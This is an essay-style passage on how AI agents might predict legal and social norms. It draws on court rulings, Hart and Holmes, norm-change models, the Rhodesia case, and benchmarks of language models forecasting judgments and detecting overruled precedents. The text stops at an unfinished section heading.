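Laws usually carry penalties, which makes it hard to separate their effect on norms from fear of punishment. A court ruling that recognises a right to marry carries no penalty for people who disapprove. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (Tankard and Paluck, 2017) reports two studies of such a ruling, the United States Supreme Court's June 2015 decision in favour of same-sex marriage.

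In the first study, described in ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*, more than 1,600 people read an article about the case before the Court decided it. Some read that a favourable ruling was likely and others that it was unlikely. Those who expected a favourable ruling were more supportive of gay marriage and thought other Americans were more supportive too. In the second study, Tankard and Paluck surveyed 1,063 people five times in the months around the real ruling. Perceived support rose after the ruling, but participants' own attitudes did not change. Liberals and conservatives showed the same pattern, according to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, an article by a co-author of the study.

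Perceived norms usually predict sanctions better than personal attitudes do. A man who dislikes same-sex marriage is less likely to say so at work if he thinks his colleagues would object. But the studies measured only what people believed about others' support, not whether anyone kept quiet as a result.

One explanation for the shift is that people trust the Court and take its decisions as a sign of where the public stands and where it is going (Princeton University, *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms*, 2017). If so, a ruling against public opinion should also move the perceived norm towards the ruling. The Court's 2022 decision in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* provided a test of this by ending the constitutional right to abortion that the Court had recognised in *Roe v. Wade*.

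Clark, Paluck and colleagues, in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, surveyed Americans before a draft of the decision leaked in May, after the leak, and after the ruling in June. They interviewed some of the same people each time and also drew separate samples. Between the leak and the ruling, perceived public support for legal abortion rose by 2.4 percentage points among the repeat participants and 2.0 in the separate samples. The researchers had not asked this question before the leak, so they may have missed part of the effect. They think extensive coverage of the opposition to the ruling explains the rise. Polls showing that most Americans supported legal access to abortion also got a lot of attention on Twitter.

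The effects of both rulings make sense if people judge the norm from the public's reaction as well as from the decision. In 2015 the Court ruled the way public opinion was already moving, so an observer who trusted the Court and one who watched only the reaction would have reached the same conclusion, but in 2022 their conclusions would have differed. An authority model that treated the Court as the source of both the law and the norm would have been right about the law after *Dobbs* but wrong about the norm. The model needs to track the law and the norm separately, and to revise its forecast when group members respond publicly to an announcement.

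*Dobbs* also changed how legitimate people considered the Court. Among repeat participants, Republicans' rating of its legitimacy rose by 3.2 points after the leak and another 4.6 after the ruling, while Democrats' rating fell by 6.5 and then 4.8. Clark and colleagues point out that the Court issued other divisive rulings in June, but none similarly prominent between the first survey and the leak. Earlier research had suggested that unpopular decisions had little effect on the Court's legitimacy. A forecaster who estimated v from the Court's record up to April 2022 would have needed two new estimates by July, one for each party.

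It may also matter which authority acts. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes a study of the 35 states that legalised same-sex marriage before the Supreme Court did so for the whole country. Anti-gay bias declined more sharply in states that had legalised it themselves. Inverse reports that bias had also been falling in the other 15 states, but rose after the federal ruling. Eric Hehman, one of the researchers, suspected that people there felt the decision threatened their values, and that the rise was temporary. The states chose whether to legalise, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the same legal change apparently had opposite effects depending on who made it, and a model that recorded only "same-sex marriage is now legal" could not have predicted that.

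### Two months' difference in age

How much an authority can change a norm also depends on the conduct in question. Lane and colleagues studied this using laws with numerical cutoffs. For example, a shopkeeper in Britain may sell alcohol to a customer aged 18 years and one month but not to one aged 17 years and 11 months. The two-month age difference makes no real difference to how much harm the alcohol does, so without a law people should judge the two sales almost identically. Any sudden drop in approval for sales to customers just under 18 is therefore an effect of the law.

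In their main experiment, 1,248 people in Britain read short stories about five such laws. Each person saw one version of each story, in which the conduct was either legal or illegal, and rated how appropriate it was from −1 to 1. The table shows how much the average rating fell between the nearest legal and illegal versions. The ranges cover a student sample and two samples of the general population.

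| Conduct | Nearest legal and illegal versions | Fall in approval |
|---|---|---|
| Selling alcohol to a youth | 18 years 1 month; 17 years 11 months | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| Sex with a young person | 16 years 1 month; 15 years 11 months | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Not declaring cash at customs | Amounts either side of the limit | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Driving after drinking | 0.079%; 0.081% alcohol in the blood | 0.38 to 0.61 |
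| Speeding on a motorway | 69 mph; 71 mph | 0.27 to 0.78 |

Some participants earned money by matching each other's answers, so they might have called whatever was illegal inappropriate just to match. To rule this out, the researchers asked one group for their personal opinions and paid another group to guess the most common one. The drops appeared there too, but not at arbitrary thresholds unrelated to the law. The published version, Lane and colleagues (2023), extends the experiments to 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China.

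Their explanation is that a breach reveals something about the person who commits it. Someone who sells alcohol to a boy a month under age risks a fine and a criminal record for one sale, so observers conclude that he cares less about others than a man who makes the same sale legally. They can conclude much less from a breach that might be accidental or that nobody can measure accurately. For example, a driver at 71 miles an hour may not have looked at the speedometer. By the same reasoning, the cooperative's neighbours should react more strongly to a pram chained to a banister than to a cello played until three minutes past eleven. An authority model therefore needs a different v for each kind of conduct, even when the same body makes all the rules.

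These experiments show the effect of laws that have been in place for some time, and changing an existing limit may have less effect than introducing one. In December 2014 Scotland lowered its drink-driving limit from 80 to 50 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood and left the punishment unchanged. Streetsblog's *Success of Drunk Driving Laws is Limited … If Drivers Have No Alternatives* (2021) reports a study which found that the lower limit may not have made the roads safer, at least where drinkers had no other way to get home. Accidents don't measure norms directly, and Scots may have come to disapprove of driving after two pints without changing what they did. But someone who predicted behaviour from the statute would have expected it to change more.

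### Rules that few people report

In the Scottish case the new rule was stricter than many people's habits. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson model this kind of conflict in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (2017). In their model, the authorities depend partly on ordinary people to report offences. People who break the law do not report others, because a report would draw attention to their own conduct. People also prefer to behave like those they deal with, so past habits influence present choices.

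A simplified version shows how a strict law can fail. Suppose a resident of the cooperative who makes noise after hours pays a fine of 10 if somebody reports it, which is certain to happen if everyone else obeys. Under a ten o'clock limit, what residents lose by obeying is spread evenly from 0 to 8, so they all obey. The meeting then moves the limit to eight o'clock, and the losses are now spread evenly from 0 to 20. Half the residents would lose more than 10 by obeying, so they break the rule and stop reporting others. That halves the chance of a report and lowers the expected fine to 5, so only a quarter still obey. The expected fine then falls to 2.5, an eighth obey, and so on until hardly anyone does.

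If the meeting had moved the limit to half past nine, and the burden of obeying had been no more than 9 for any resident, everyone would have complied. Residents might then have rearranged their evenings, which would have made a further half-hour easier to accept. Acemoglu and Jackson similarly find that a government can change behaviour by tightening a law gradually where an abrupt change would cause widespread lawbreaking. To apply this finding, an agent needs to know how far a new rule departs from current behaviour and who would have to report a breach. It should also be careful about generalising from a failure, because neighbours who ignored the eight o'clock limit may still follow the board's next rule if it is less demanding.

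Sometimes a group ignores the law because it already has a rule of its own that works. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found this among ranchers in Shasta County, California (*Order without Law*, 1991). Much of the county was "open range", where cattle owners were generally not liable for accidental damage their animals did on a neighbour's unfenced land. The county's board of supervisors could close an area of the range, making owners liable for such damage there. Economists had used almost the same situation, based on a 1960 example by Ronald Coase, to illustrate how neighbours bargain on the basis of their legal rights.

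Ellickson found that the legal status of the range had no apparent effect on how neighbours settled these disputes. In both kinds of area, they thought an owner should look after his animals and make good any damage they caused. People put up with small losses because they expected to cause some themselves, and they kept a rough mental account of who owed whom a favour. If an owner repeatedly let his cattle stray, his neighbours complained to him, gossiped about him and eventually threatened the animals. They rarely went to court, and many misunderstood the law.

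An agent that knew the supervisors had closed part of the range would have wrongly predicted that responsibility for stray cattle would shift there. A first-order learner would have noticed no change, because the ranchers' behaviour stayed the same. The supervisors still had some authority, though. Ranchers fought hard over proposals to close the range, partly because they thought a closure would make them liable when a car hit a cow. Highway collisions, which usually involved strangers and larger sums, also went to insurers and lawyers more often. An authority model of Shasta County would therefore need to include the relationship between the parties, with a low v for a dispute between two ranchers who expect to be neighbours for decades and a higher one for a dispute between a rancher and a passing motorist.

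### Change without a lawmaker

Norms also change when no authority has acted. The Orma herders of Kenya held their land in common for centuries, then began asking the government for cooperative ranches. Bridewealth, which structured the exchange of property at marriage, may be giving way to a form of dowry. People who once had to marry outside their clan now marry within it, sometimes within the extended family. Ensminger and Jack Knight think bargaining mattered most in these changes, but they also consider two other mechanisms and explain when each should apply.

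One explanation for a norm is coordination. If everyone gains equally from having some common rule, as with driving on one side of the road, people will use whatever information draws their attention to one option. A second is competition, in which people whose arrangements produce more for everyone involved crowd out those whose arrangements produce less. Ensminger and Knight think coordination is less plausible where a norm benefits some people more than others, because those who lose by it have a reason to hold out for a different one.

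The effect of an announcement also depends on whether people's interests conflict. If the residents only want to agree on which side of the hallway to keep clear, almost any unambiguous notice will do, even one from the annoyed tenant with no power to make rules. A notice may not be enough to settle whether prams can stand there at all, because allowing them benefits parents at the expense of people who have to squeeze past. An authority model should therefore include who gains and who loses from a proposed change. Where interests conflict, the agent should rely less on the fact that someone has announced a change and more on who is in a position to resist it. The request for ranches also shows that the two routes can meet, since people who want a norm changed may ask an authority to change it.

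Noblit and Hadfield (2023), in *Normative Conflict and Normative Change*, ask whether a group with no political or legal institution could replace a norm with a better one just by fighting over it. This is difficult because punishment protects bad norms as well as good ones. They cite a model by Panchanathan and Boyd in which members withhold help from anyone who breaks the existing norm. In that model, a better norm cannot get started even if every member would prefer it, because the first person to follow it loses everyone's help.

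In Noblit and Hadfield's model, the members of a group each contribute to one of two public goods and punish those who contribute to the other. Everybody starts with the first. Then a "change agent" appears, who contributes to the second and punishes whoever does not. A member who gives in to the change agent avoids that conflict but starts a new one with the rest of the group. Giving in pays if

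D + A > (n − 2) × R

where n is the size of the group, D is what the member gains directly by switching, A is the cost of conflict with the change agent, and R is the cost of conflict with one ordinary member.

Suppose there are ten people, each conflict with an ordinary member lowers a person's payoff by 1.5, and contributing to the old good lowers it as much as contributing to the new one. A contribution to the old good produces benefits of 10, shared equally, and a contribution to the new one produces 20. Switching gives a member 1 more from her own contribution, so D is 1. The right-hand side is 8 × 1.5, or 12, so conflict with the change agent has to lower her payoff by more than 11. If the new good produced 40, D would be 3 and the threshold would fall to 9. A norm that is better for the group is therefore somewhat easier to introduce, unlike in models where people only punish and never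 give in.

However, the change agent has to be a worse enemy to have than nearly everyone else combined, which Noblit and Hadfield call *social differentiation*. Their result also requires that the extra power come from following the new norm, and that the individual hold it alone, without needing others to coordinate their punishment. They describe both assumptions as highly restrictive. An agent could apply the idea to the cooperative by noting whether any one person can make life difficult for the others, as the owner of the only parking spaces might.

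The inequality also suggests why a norm can change so much faster when an authority changes it. Switching is hard because it brings conflict with the n − 2 members who have not switched. If the members' meeting announces the new norm and everyone expects everyone else to follow it, they switch together and avoid that conflict. Without a meeting, the old norm's defenders have to give way one at a time, and a newcomer would probably hear many arguments in the hallway before the rule about prams changed. A first-order learner that counted only how often people complained would have no reason to expect the change until it happened. An agent that also noted who was arguing, and who had started to give in, could predict the change without knowing of anyone entitled to make it.

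## Predicting how disputed cases will be decided

The neighbours now agree that quiet begins at eleven. The woman with the cello buys an electric one and plays it through headphones at half past eleven. The man downstairs can't hear the music, but he hears her foot tapping and complains to the caretaker. They both know the rule, but it doesn't settle whether a tapping foot is noise.

Hart's example of this problem was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly covers a car, but people may disagree about roller skates or a toy car with a motor. He thought general words always have doubtful cases, where whoever applies the rule has to make a choice it leaves open. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that also proposed the measure of normative competence, Hadfield and her co-authors point out that private instructions have gaps too. An employer can't tell an agent what to do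 in every situation, so the agent falls back on the surrounding laws and norms, which also have gaps.

The likely outcome of the foot-tapping dispute therefore depends on who decides it. If the caretaker decides, and counts anything the man downstairs can hear as noise, the woman tapping her foot will lose. If the complaint reaches the members' meeting, and most members have children who run about in the evening, she will probably win. Someone who knew only the rule could tell that the case was doubtful but couldn't predict the outcome.

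### Prophecies and scorers

Oliver Wendell Holmes made prediction central to his account of law. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), an address he gave while a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts, he asked his audience to look at the law as a bad man would. The bad man cares nothing for ethics but wants to avoid paying damages or going to jail, so he asks what the courts are likely to do to him. Holmes thought this was the right question, and he defined "the law" as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". A legal duty, in his account, was a prediction that a court would make someone suffer for doing or failing to do certain things.

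This is a good description of what a client wants from a lawyer, but Hart objected that it cannot describe what a judge does. He compared courts with the scorer in a game. Players who have been keeping score themselves, and sometimes disagreeing, appoint a scorer and agree that his rulings are final. The scoring rule stays the same, for example that a goal counts if the whole ball crosses the line, and the scorer's job is to apply it as well as he can. He does not try to predict his own ruling, because he would have nothing to base the prediction on.

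A scorer's rulings are final because nobody can overturn them, but they can still be wrong. If he allows a goal when the ball stopped on the line, the goal counts even though he has made a mistake. Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says, so the scorer cannot be wrong. An ordinary game can continue despite a few bad rulings, but if the scorer ignored the line often enough, the players would no longer be playing the same game.

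The comparison gives a forecaster a reason to learn the scoring rule. The scorer looks at the ball and the line, so someone who does the same will usually agree with him, even if she has never seen him work. If he gets one close call in twenty wrong, her forecasts of close calls can be right about 95 per cent of the time. In the game of scorer's discretion, the line would not help her, and she would have to study his moods and friendships instead. Courts fall between the two games. A forecaster can use the rule to predict most rulings in clear cases, but in doubtful ones the judge's own leanings matter more, and so do principles that nobody enacted, as in Dworkin's example of the murderous heir.

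Holmes's description does fit some judges. When an American federal court has to apply state law to a question that the state's highest court has never answered, it tries to predict how that court would answer. But the judges on the state's highest court can't decide the question by predicting their own decision, so they have to apply the law without relying on a prediction.

### Which decisions count

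A court's mistake can bind other courts for years, unlike a wrongly allowed goal, which affects one match. To predict how a dispute will be decided, an agent therefore needs to model jurisdiction, hierarchy, precedent, finality and enforcement, as well as how a judge reads the rule.

*Jurisdiction* determines who may hear a case. The Knight essay gives the example of a religious congregation in the United States, which may decide that a member dressed immodestly and shun her for it, but which federal law forbids to beat her. An agent should therefore predict how the congregation's elders would judge her dress and how the courts would judge a beating.

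When courts disagree, the higher court's view prevails. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) describes the hierarchy in England and Wales, with the Supreme Court at the top, followed by the Court of Appeal, the High Court and about 170 County Courts. The Court of Appeal must follow its own earlier decisions. The Supreme Court normally follows its own too, but may depart from them when that seems right. County Court decisions are not binding on any court.

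In the model of precedent in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), a past decision is potentially binding on a court if it supports an outcome in the new case and comes from a court that the new court must follow. It does not bind if a court with the power to overrule it has done so, or if it was decided *per incuriam*, meaning that the judges disregarded a precedent they had no authority to ignore.

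For instance, if the Court of Appeal favoured tenants in 2015 and the High Court favoured landlords in 2020 without mentioning the earlier decision, a County Court judge should follow the 2015 decision, because the High Court had no authority to depart from it. An agent that relied on the newest decision would instead expect the landlord to win. If the Supreme Court overruled the 2015 decision in 2022, however, the landlord should win.

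According to *PriCL* (2015), a framework for reasoning about privacy cases, a binding decision requires later courts to follow only the reasoning that was necessary for the result, and only in similar cases. A judge can *distinguish* a precedent by explaining why its facts differ. In civil law countries such as Germany, higher courts' decisions usually carry more authority without strictly binding lower courts, so a forecaster there should treat those decisions as strong evidence of what a lower court will do.

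A judgment reaches *finality* when the highest court has ruled or the deadline for an appeal has passed, and the agent can then stop expecting changes. *Enforcement* comes next, and a final judgment for money is worth little to a creditor if the debtor has no money or if no official will collect it.

### From a trial to a final ruling

Suppose a trial court will find a defendant liable with probability 0.7. The loser appeals in 30 per cent of cases, whichever side lost, and 40 per cent of appeals succeed and reverse the result. A ruling therefore has a 12 per cent chance of being reversed. The final chance of liability is the chance that the court finds liability and the finding survives, plus the chance that it finds none and an appeal reverses it:

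0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.652

So the final chance is about 65 per cent. The correction is small because most losers do not appeal. In a test case where either side would appeal a loss, the chance falls to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54 per cent.

The forecast should also change as the case proceeds. Once the trial court has found liability, the claimant's chance of ultimately winning rises to 88 per cent, and if the defendant then appeals, it drops to 60 per cent. The forecast also depends on what a successful appeal does. If it only leads to a new trial with the same odds as the first and no further appeal, the chance at the outset stays at 70 per cent. If the claimant cares about the money, she also has to consider whether the defendant will pay. If defendants pay four final judgments in five, her chance of collecting is about 52 per cent.

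An agent that had learned only from trial verdicts would predict 70 per cent throughout. One that had learned from final outcomes might correctly predict 65 per cent without knowing that an appeal court existed. But its predictions would be wrong when something changed the appeals, such as a higher filing fee or a new appeal judge who disagreed with the trial court about the law.

### A supplier and its taxes

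The Knight essay gives the example of an AI agent that chooses a retailer's suppliers. The retailer has told it to consider price, quality and each supplier's record of keeping its contracts. Then the agent learns that a long-standing supplier has been accused of not paying its taxes, which the instructions don't cover. In one version, the accusation comes from many people on social media. In another, a lower court has found the supplier guilty. The elected official who wanted a supplier dropped had other complaints, but he could just as well write about unpaid taxes.

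All three messages link the supplier with unpaid tax, but an agent that treated them as equal evidence would make several mistakes. The first is counting repetitions as new evidence. Suppose the agent starts with a 5 per cent chance that the courts will finally find the supplier guilty, and one anonymous post doubles the odds, raising the chance to about 10 per cent. If nine more people repeat the post without any knowledge of their own, the chance should stay there. An agent that treated the ten posts as independent would double the odds ten times and reach 98 per cent. That is higher than the 88 per cent it should assign after a trial court found the supplier guilty, if appeals went as in the example above.

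The agent would also miss that the court's decision, unlike the posts, changes the supplier's legal position. Like the scorer's ruling, the court's finding counts even if it is wrong, until a higher court reverses it. If the agent has seen receipts proving that the supplier paid, it should expect an appeal to be more likely to succeed, but still expect banks and tax officials to act on the finding in the meantime.

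The official has no power to decide who owes tax. If he would have sent the same message about any supplier that opposed him, the message is not evidence about the supplier's taxes. It is still relevant to predicting what he will do, because he may make trouble for the retailer if the agent ignores it. Customers may also boycott the retailer over false posts. The agent should therefore forecast the outcome of the court case separately from what the official and the customers will do.

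An agent that matches keywords could misjudge another version of the tax scenario, in which the supplier has only expressed political support for not paying taxes. Expressing that opinion is not a breach. Elsewhere in the essay, a supplier has won a small claims judgment against the retailer for unpaid bills and wants to be paid before it delivers again. The judgment is equally valid in the variant where the supplier can't do without the retailer and the one where the retailer can't do without the supplier, but a forecaster should expect quicker payment in the second.

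Hadfield and her co-authors suggest that a state could run a service, as part of a Model Specification Institution, that agents could query to check whether a valid court order exists. This would help an agent distinguish the court's finding from the posts. The service would not estimate how likely the order was to survive an appeal, and it would mislead agents that relied on it if the state was slow to record reversals.

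### How well machines forecast judgments

Before language models, the best-known forecasts concerned the United States Supreme Court. In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2017), Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman trained a statistical model on the Court's past decisions and tested it on nearly two centuries of cases, using only information from before each decision. It correctly predicted 70.2 per cent of outcomes and 71.9 per cent of individual votes. Its inputs included the justice, the type of issue and the court the case came from, but not the text of the legal arguments, so it modelled the justices' behaviour more than their legal reasoning.

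*DRAssist* (2025) mentions an earlier algorithm that got 83 per cent of individual justices' votes right. But it inferred each vote from how the other eight justices voted in the same case, so nobody could have used it before the decision.

Language models can read the facts and the law, but it is unclear how much this has improved forecasts. *When Large Language Models Meet Law* (Shao et al., 2025) describes a study of Indian Supreme Court cases in which language models predicted the relevant statutes better than older methods did, but predicted the outcome less well.

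Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 recent free speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. With a plain prompt, the model predicted the court's ruling correctly in 82 per cent of them. With a step-by-step method, it was correct in 77 per cent, whether a legal expert wrote the method or the model derived it from the court's own guide. Always answering "violation" would also have been correct in 77 per cent, one case fewer than with the plain prompt.

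The expert's method did improve the written reasoning, whose thoroughness three law students rated at 4.45 out of 5, against 3.95 with the plain prompt. The forecasts did not improve, which may be chance in a sample of 22 cases, but the result is a reason not to judge a forecaster by how much it sounds like a lawyer. The task was also easier than real forecasting in some ways, because the model read the court's own summary of the facts, written after hearing both sides, and received a list of the precedents that the court went on to cite.

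Asking a model to forecast a judgment is different from asking it to decide the case. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) told 40 language models to pretend to be a Supreme Court judge in 1,749 cases, so in Hart's terms they were acting as scorers. Most agreed about equally often with justices appointed by either party. An agent that used its own verdict as its forecast would do well in the many cases where the justices are unanimous, but could easily go wrong where they split.

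### Overruled cases and repealed laws

A forecaster that relies on a precedent needs to know whether that precedent still stands. In 2023, *LegalBench* tested a simple version of this skill by giving models an excerpt from a judgment and asking whether it overruled an earlier decision. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) used whole Supreme Court opinions, with a median length of 17,607 words. Its dataset contained 236 pairs, each consisting of a decision and the case or cases it expressly overruled.

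The models first had to name every overruled case. They then had to say whether the later decision overruled the earlier one (always true) and whether the earlier one overruled the later (always false). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Name the overruled cases | Confirm the overruling | Reject the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 75.4 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 | 42.4 | 100.0 |
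| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5 | 6.4 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8 | 11.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.1 | 1.3 | 97.5 |

The questions in the last column can be answered without knowing any law, because the prompt gave the years and a court cannot overrule a decision that does not exist yet. Yet when models had to name cases themselves, they sometimes claimed that a court had overruled a later decision. Asked what a 1914 decision had overruled, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named a case from 1925. The low scores for confirming an overruling have more than one cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times, while GPT-5 did so three times but wrongly denied 55 overrulings. Answering "unknown" does less harm than wrongly denying an overruling if somebody checks the cases left open.

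Later courts more often weaken a precedent than overrule it. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, asked models to classify how later judgments had treated 239 cited cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on five broad categories (79.1 per cent), and GPT-5-mini scored highest on the finer ones (67.7 per cent). Gemini's score is less impressive than it looks, because "limited or distinguished" was an acceptable label for 156 of the cases, so always giving that answer would have scored 65 per cent. Gemini also missed nine of the 30 precedents that a court had invalidated, which would be the most damaging kind of error for a forecaster.

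Models can also make the opposite mistake. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), several rejected valid citations when the surrounding passage criticised or distinguished another case. They apparently detected the criticism but did not identify which case it applied to.

Disputes about statutes often depend on which version applied on a certain date. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) presents 312 questions about amended German laws, written with the help of a language model and checked by legal experts. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver on 3 March 2017, although a judge is available. The order was unlawful because only a judge could order a sample at that time, except in emergencies. The legislature gave the police that power in such cases from 24 August 2017, so a model that applied only the current law would get the answer wrong.

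On 115 questions about amendments made after its training data ended, ChatGPT-5.1 gave the right outcome from memory 40 per cent of the time, but its reasoning was never fully correct. Many of the questions had a yes or no answer, and random guessing would have done at least as well on those. When a program supplied only the texts in force on the relevant date, the model's score rose to 83 per cent. On 113 questions about older law, the same method raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 35 to about 80 per cent and ChatGPT-5.2's from 50 to 73 per cent. With web search, ChatGPT-5.2 scored 47 per cent. Models that searched the web did noticeably better on questions about recent years than on earlier ones.

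In these tests the program, not the model, chose the version of the law. This is sensible when the date of the events determines which version applies. However, *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that although courts generally apply the law in force when the events happened, they may apply a newer provision to fill a gap in the old law or to protect someone's rights better. In those cases, a strict date filter would remove the text the court was going to use.

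### Memory, texts and registers

A model can also answer correctly because it has memorised the result. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the strongest models picked what the court had held about three times in four when they were given only the case's citation. Guessing would have been right one time in five. Raina and colleagues chose recent cases because they had found that models memorise well-known ones, although GPT-5.4's training data still overlapped with part of their sample. Memorisation may also have contributed to GPT-5's results on overruling. It named the overruled cases correctly for 82 per cent of decisions since 1954 but only 35 per cent of those before 1882, though Zhang and colleagues also point to the older opinions' archaic language.

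*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) compared how well language models answer legal questions from memory and with the relevant texts supplied. The 1,127 multiple-choice questions were about how one European Union act affects another, for example by repealing it, correcting it or extending its validity. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5 per cent correctly from memory and 97.5 per cent when given the two acts. When another model altered the acts to point to a wrong answer, for instance by changing a date, Gemini's score fell to 14.0 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The largest open model tested, GPT-OSS 120B, fell from 92.5 to 13.4 per cent.

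Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models trust official-looking texts too much, and their prompt did allow the models to disregard misleading material. But the models had no way to check where the text came from. A careful lawyer given a forged regulation with a plausible date would probably follow it too, unless she remembered the real one or could look it up. Relying on the text rather than memory is usually right when the law may have changed.

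In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) gave models two sources that disagreed. Each model had to check whether an answer cited an internet technical standard that was still in force or one that a newer standard had replaced. It saw the title, date and summary of both the old and the new document, and in some versions also a line from a register of replacements. The researchers had deleted half the replacements from the register, so it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each model identified as replaced.

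| | Both documents, no register | Both documents and the incomplete register |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The incomplete register made every model worse at spotting replaced standards, even though the same prompt contained evidence against it. With a complete register, the models caught nearly every replaced standard, so relying on a register was not a mistake in itself. When warned that the register might be incomplete, every model except Gemma caught most of the standards that the register had caused it to miss. The warning also brought back false alarms, in which models treated a standard as replaced when a newer one had only updated it. When models had only the documents, all their false alarms involved nearly identical titles, so they may have been judging by resemblance. An agent that consulted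 a state's list of court orders could similarly miss a reversal that a clerk had not yet entered.

None of these experiments makes a model choose between conflicting decisions from courts of different rank. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes the closest tests, from the GPT-4 period, in which models had to name the court that had decided a case or say whether it had upheld the court below. The models were less accurate about local courts than about the highest ones. But a model can name the court from memory without being able to work out whom the decision binds.

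A better test would use an invented country, so the model could not rely on remembered outcomes. Researchers would give the model two conflicting rulings and a description of the courts, and ask it to predict which ruling a third court would follow. They would then swap the ranks of the two courts, changing nothing else. A model that applied the court hierarchy should change its answer, while one that chose the newer or better-argued ruling would not. The correct answers could come from a formal model of precedent like the one for England and Wales. This would test whether a model can identify which source ought to prevail. To test whether it can predict the decisions of real judges, who sometimes depart from precedent, researchers would also need many more than 22 judgments issued after its training ended.

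## Rival and false claims to authority

A hierarchy of courts helps a forecaster only while officials agree on who ranks above whom. Hart discussed the breakdown of this agreement as part of the *pathology* of legal systems. In a healthy system, officials share a rule of recognition and the population generally obeys the laws valid under it. Either condition can fail while the other holds.

Hart's example of divided officials comes from South Africa. In 1951 its Parliament passed an act removing Coloured voters in the Cape from the common electoral roll. It did so by ordinary majorities, although the constitution required a two-thirds majority of both houses sitting together. The highest court declared the act invalid. Parliament then made itself a special court of appeal and reversed that decision, but the ordinary courts declared the special court invalid too. The government eventually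 gave up this method. During the dispute, a forecaster needed to know whether the officials who kept the electoral roll would follow Parliament or the judges.

The population can also stop following the officials, for example after a revolution or an enemy occupation. Hart thought nobody could fix the exact moment when this ends a legal system. While the old order still had a considerable chance of returning, he thought nobody could say without qualification that it had ceased to exist. Courts sometimes have to decide cases during that interval, and anyone who assumed they would side with whoever was in control would often have been wrong.

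### A prisoner in Rhodesia

On 6 November 1965 the justice minister of Southern Rhodesia, a self-governing British colony, ordered the detention of Daniel Madzimbamuto without trial. The order was lawful because the governor had proclaimed a state of emergency the day before. Five days later, the prime minister, Ian Smith, and his colleagues declared independence without Britain's consent. The governor announced that they no longer held office, but told judges, police and civil servants to continue their normal work. Britain then suspended the colony's legislature and declared that any law made in defiance of the suspension was void. Smith's government ignored this and adopted its own constitution.

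The emergency expired in February 1966, and extending it lawfully required the legislature, which was suspended. Smith's government extended it under the new constitution and kept Madzimbamuto in prison. His wife sued, and in 1968 her case, *Madzimbamuto v. Lardner-Burke*, reached the Privy Council in London, the highest court of appeal for British colonies. By then judges had used several tests to decide whether the new emergency regulations had any legal force.

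| Judges | Test | Regulations valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Two trial judges in Rhodesia | Would there be chaos if courts ignored the only effective government? | Yes |
| Chief Justice Beadle, on appeal in Rhodesia | Is the government in effective control, and likely to remain so? | Yes, if they conformed to the old constitution |
| Four of the five judges in London | Has the UK Parliament left anyone in Rhodesia the power to make laws? | No |
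| Lord Pearce, dissenting in London | Does ordinary life require the measure, and does it leave citizens' rights intact and give the usurpers no direct help? | Yes |

The majority in London accepted that a revolution can create a new legal order. Courts in Pakistan and Uganda had recently recognised governments that came to power unlawfully, and the majority saw no reason to disagree with the results, because those governments had no rival left. But in Rhodesia, Britain was still trying to regain control, and nobody could say whether it would succeed. The majority also refused to make an exception for necessity, since Parliament had already legislated on who could make laws. Yet Britain had not used its power to make laws for the colony's peace, order and good government.

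A predictor that assumed authority lay with whoever had effective control would have correctly expected the prisoner to stay in prison in Rhodesia. He won his first appeal there because the regulation used against him was broader than the original one, but the minister immediately issued a new order under a narrower regulation. The predictor would have been wrong about the judgment in London, but right that Smith's government would not accept it. *The Privy Council and the Gentle Revolution* notes that the government no longer recognised that court's jurisdiction.

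Rhodesia's judges could hardly obey the judgment and go on working, because their daily business involved the new government's laws. In a later case they held that the success of the revolution had annulled the old constitution, and they continued to serve as the new government's judges. One of the appeal judges, John Fieldsend, resigned.

The judges in Rhodesia had no legal power to replace the country's test of what counted as law, but their decision to carry on helped to replace it. Barczentewicz (2019), in *Constitutional Change and the Rule of Recognition*, argues that nobody can change an ultimate rule of recognition by exercising a legal power, and proposes the term "legal ability" for people's influence over such changes. An authority model that lists only legal powers would leave out what the judges did.

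### Gold in London

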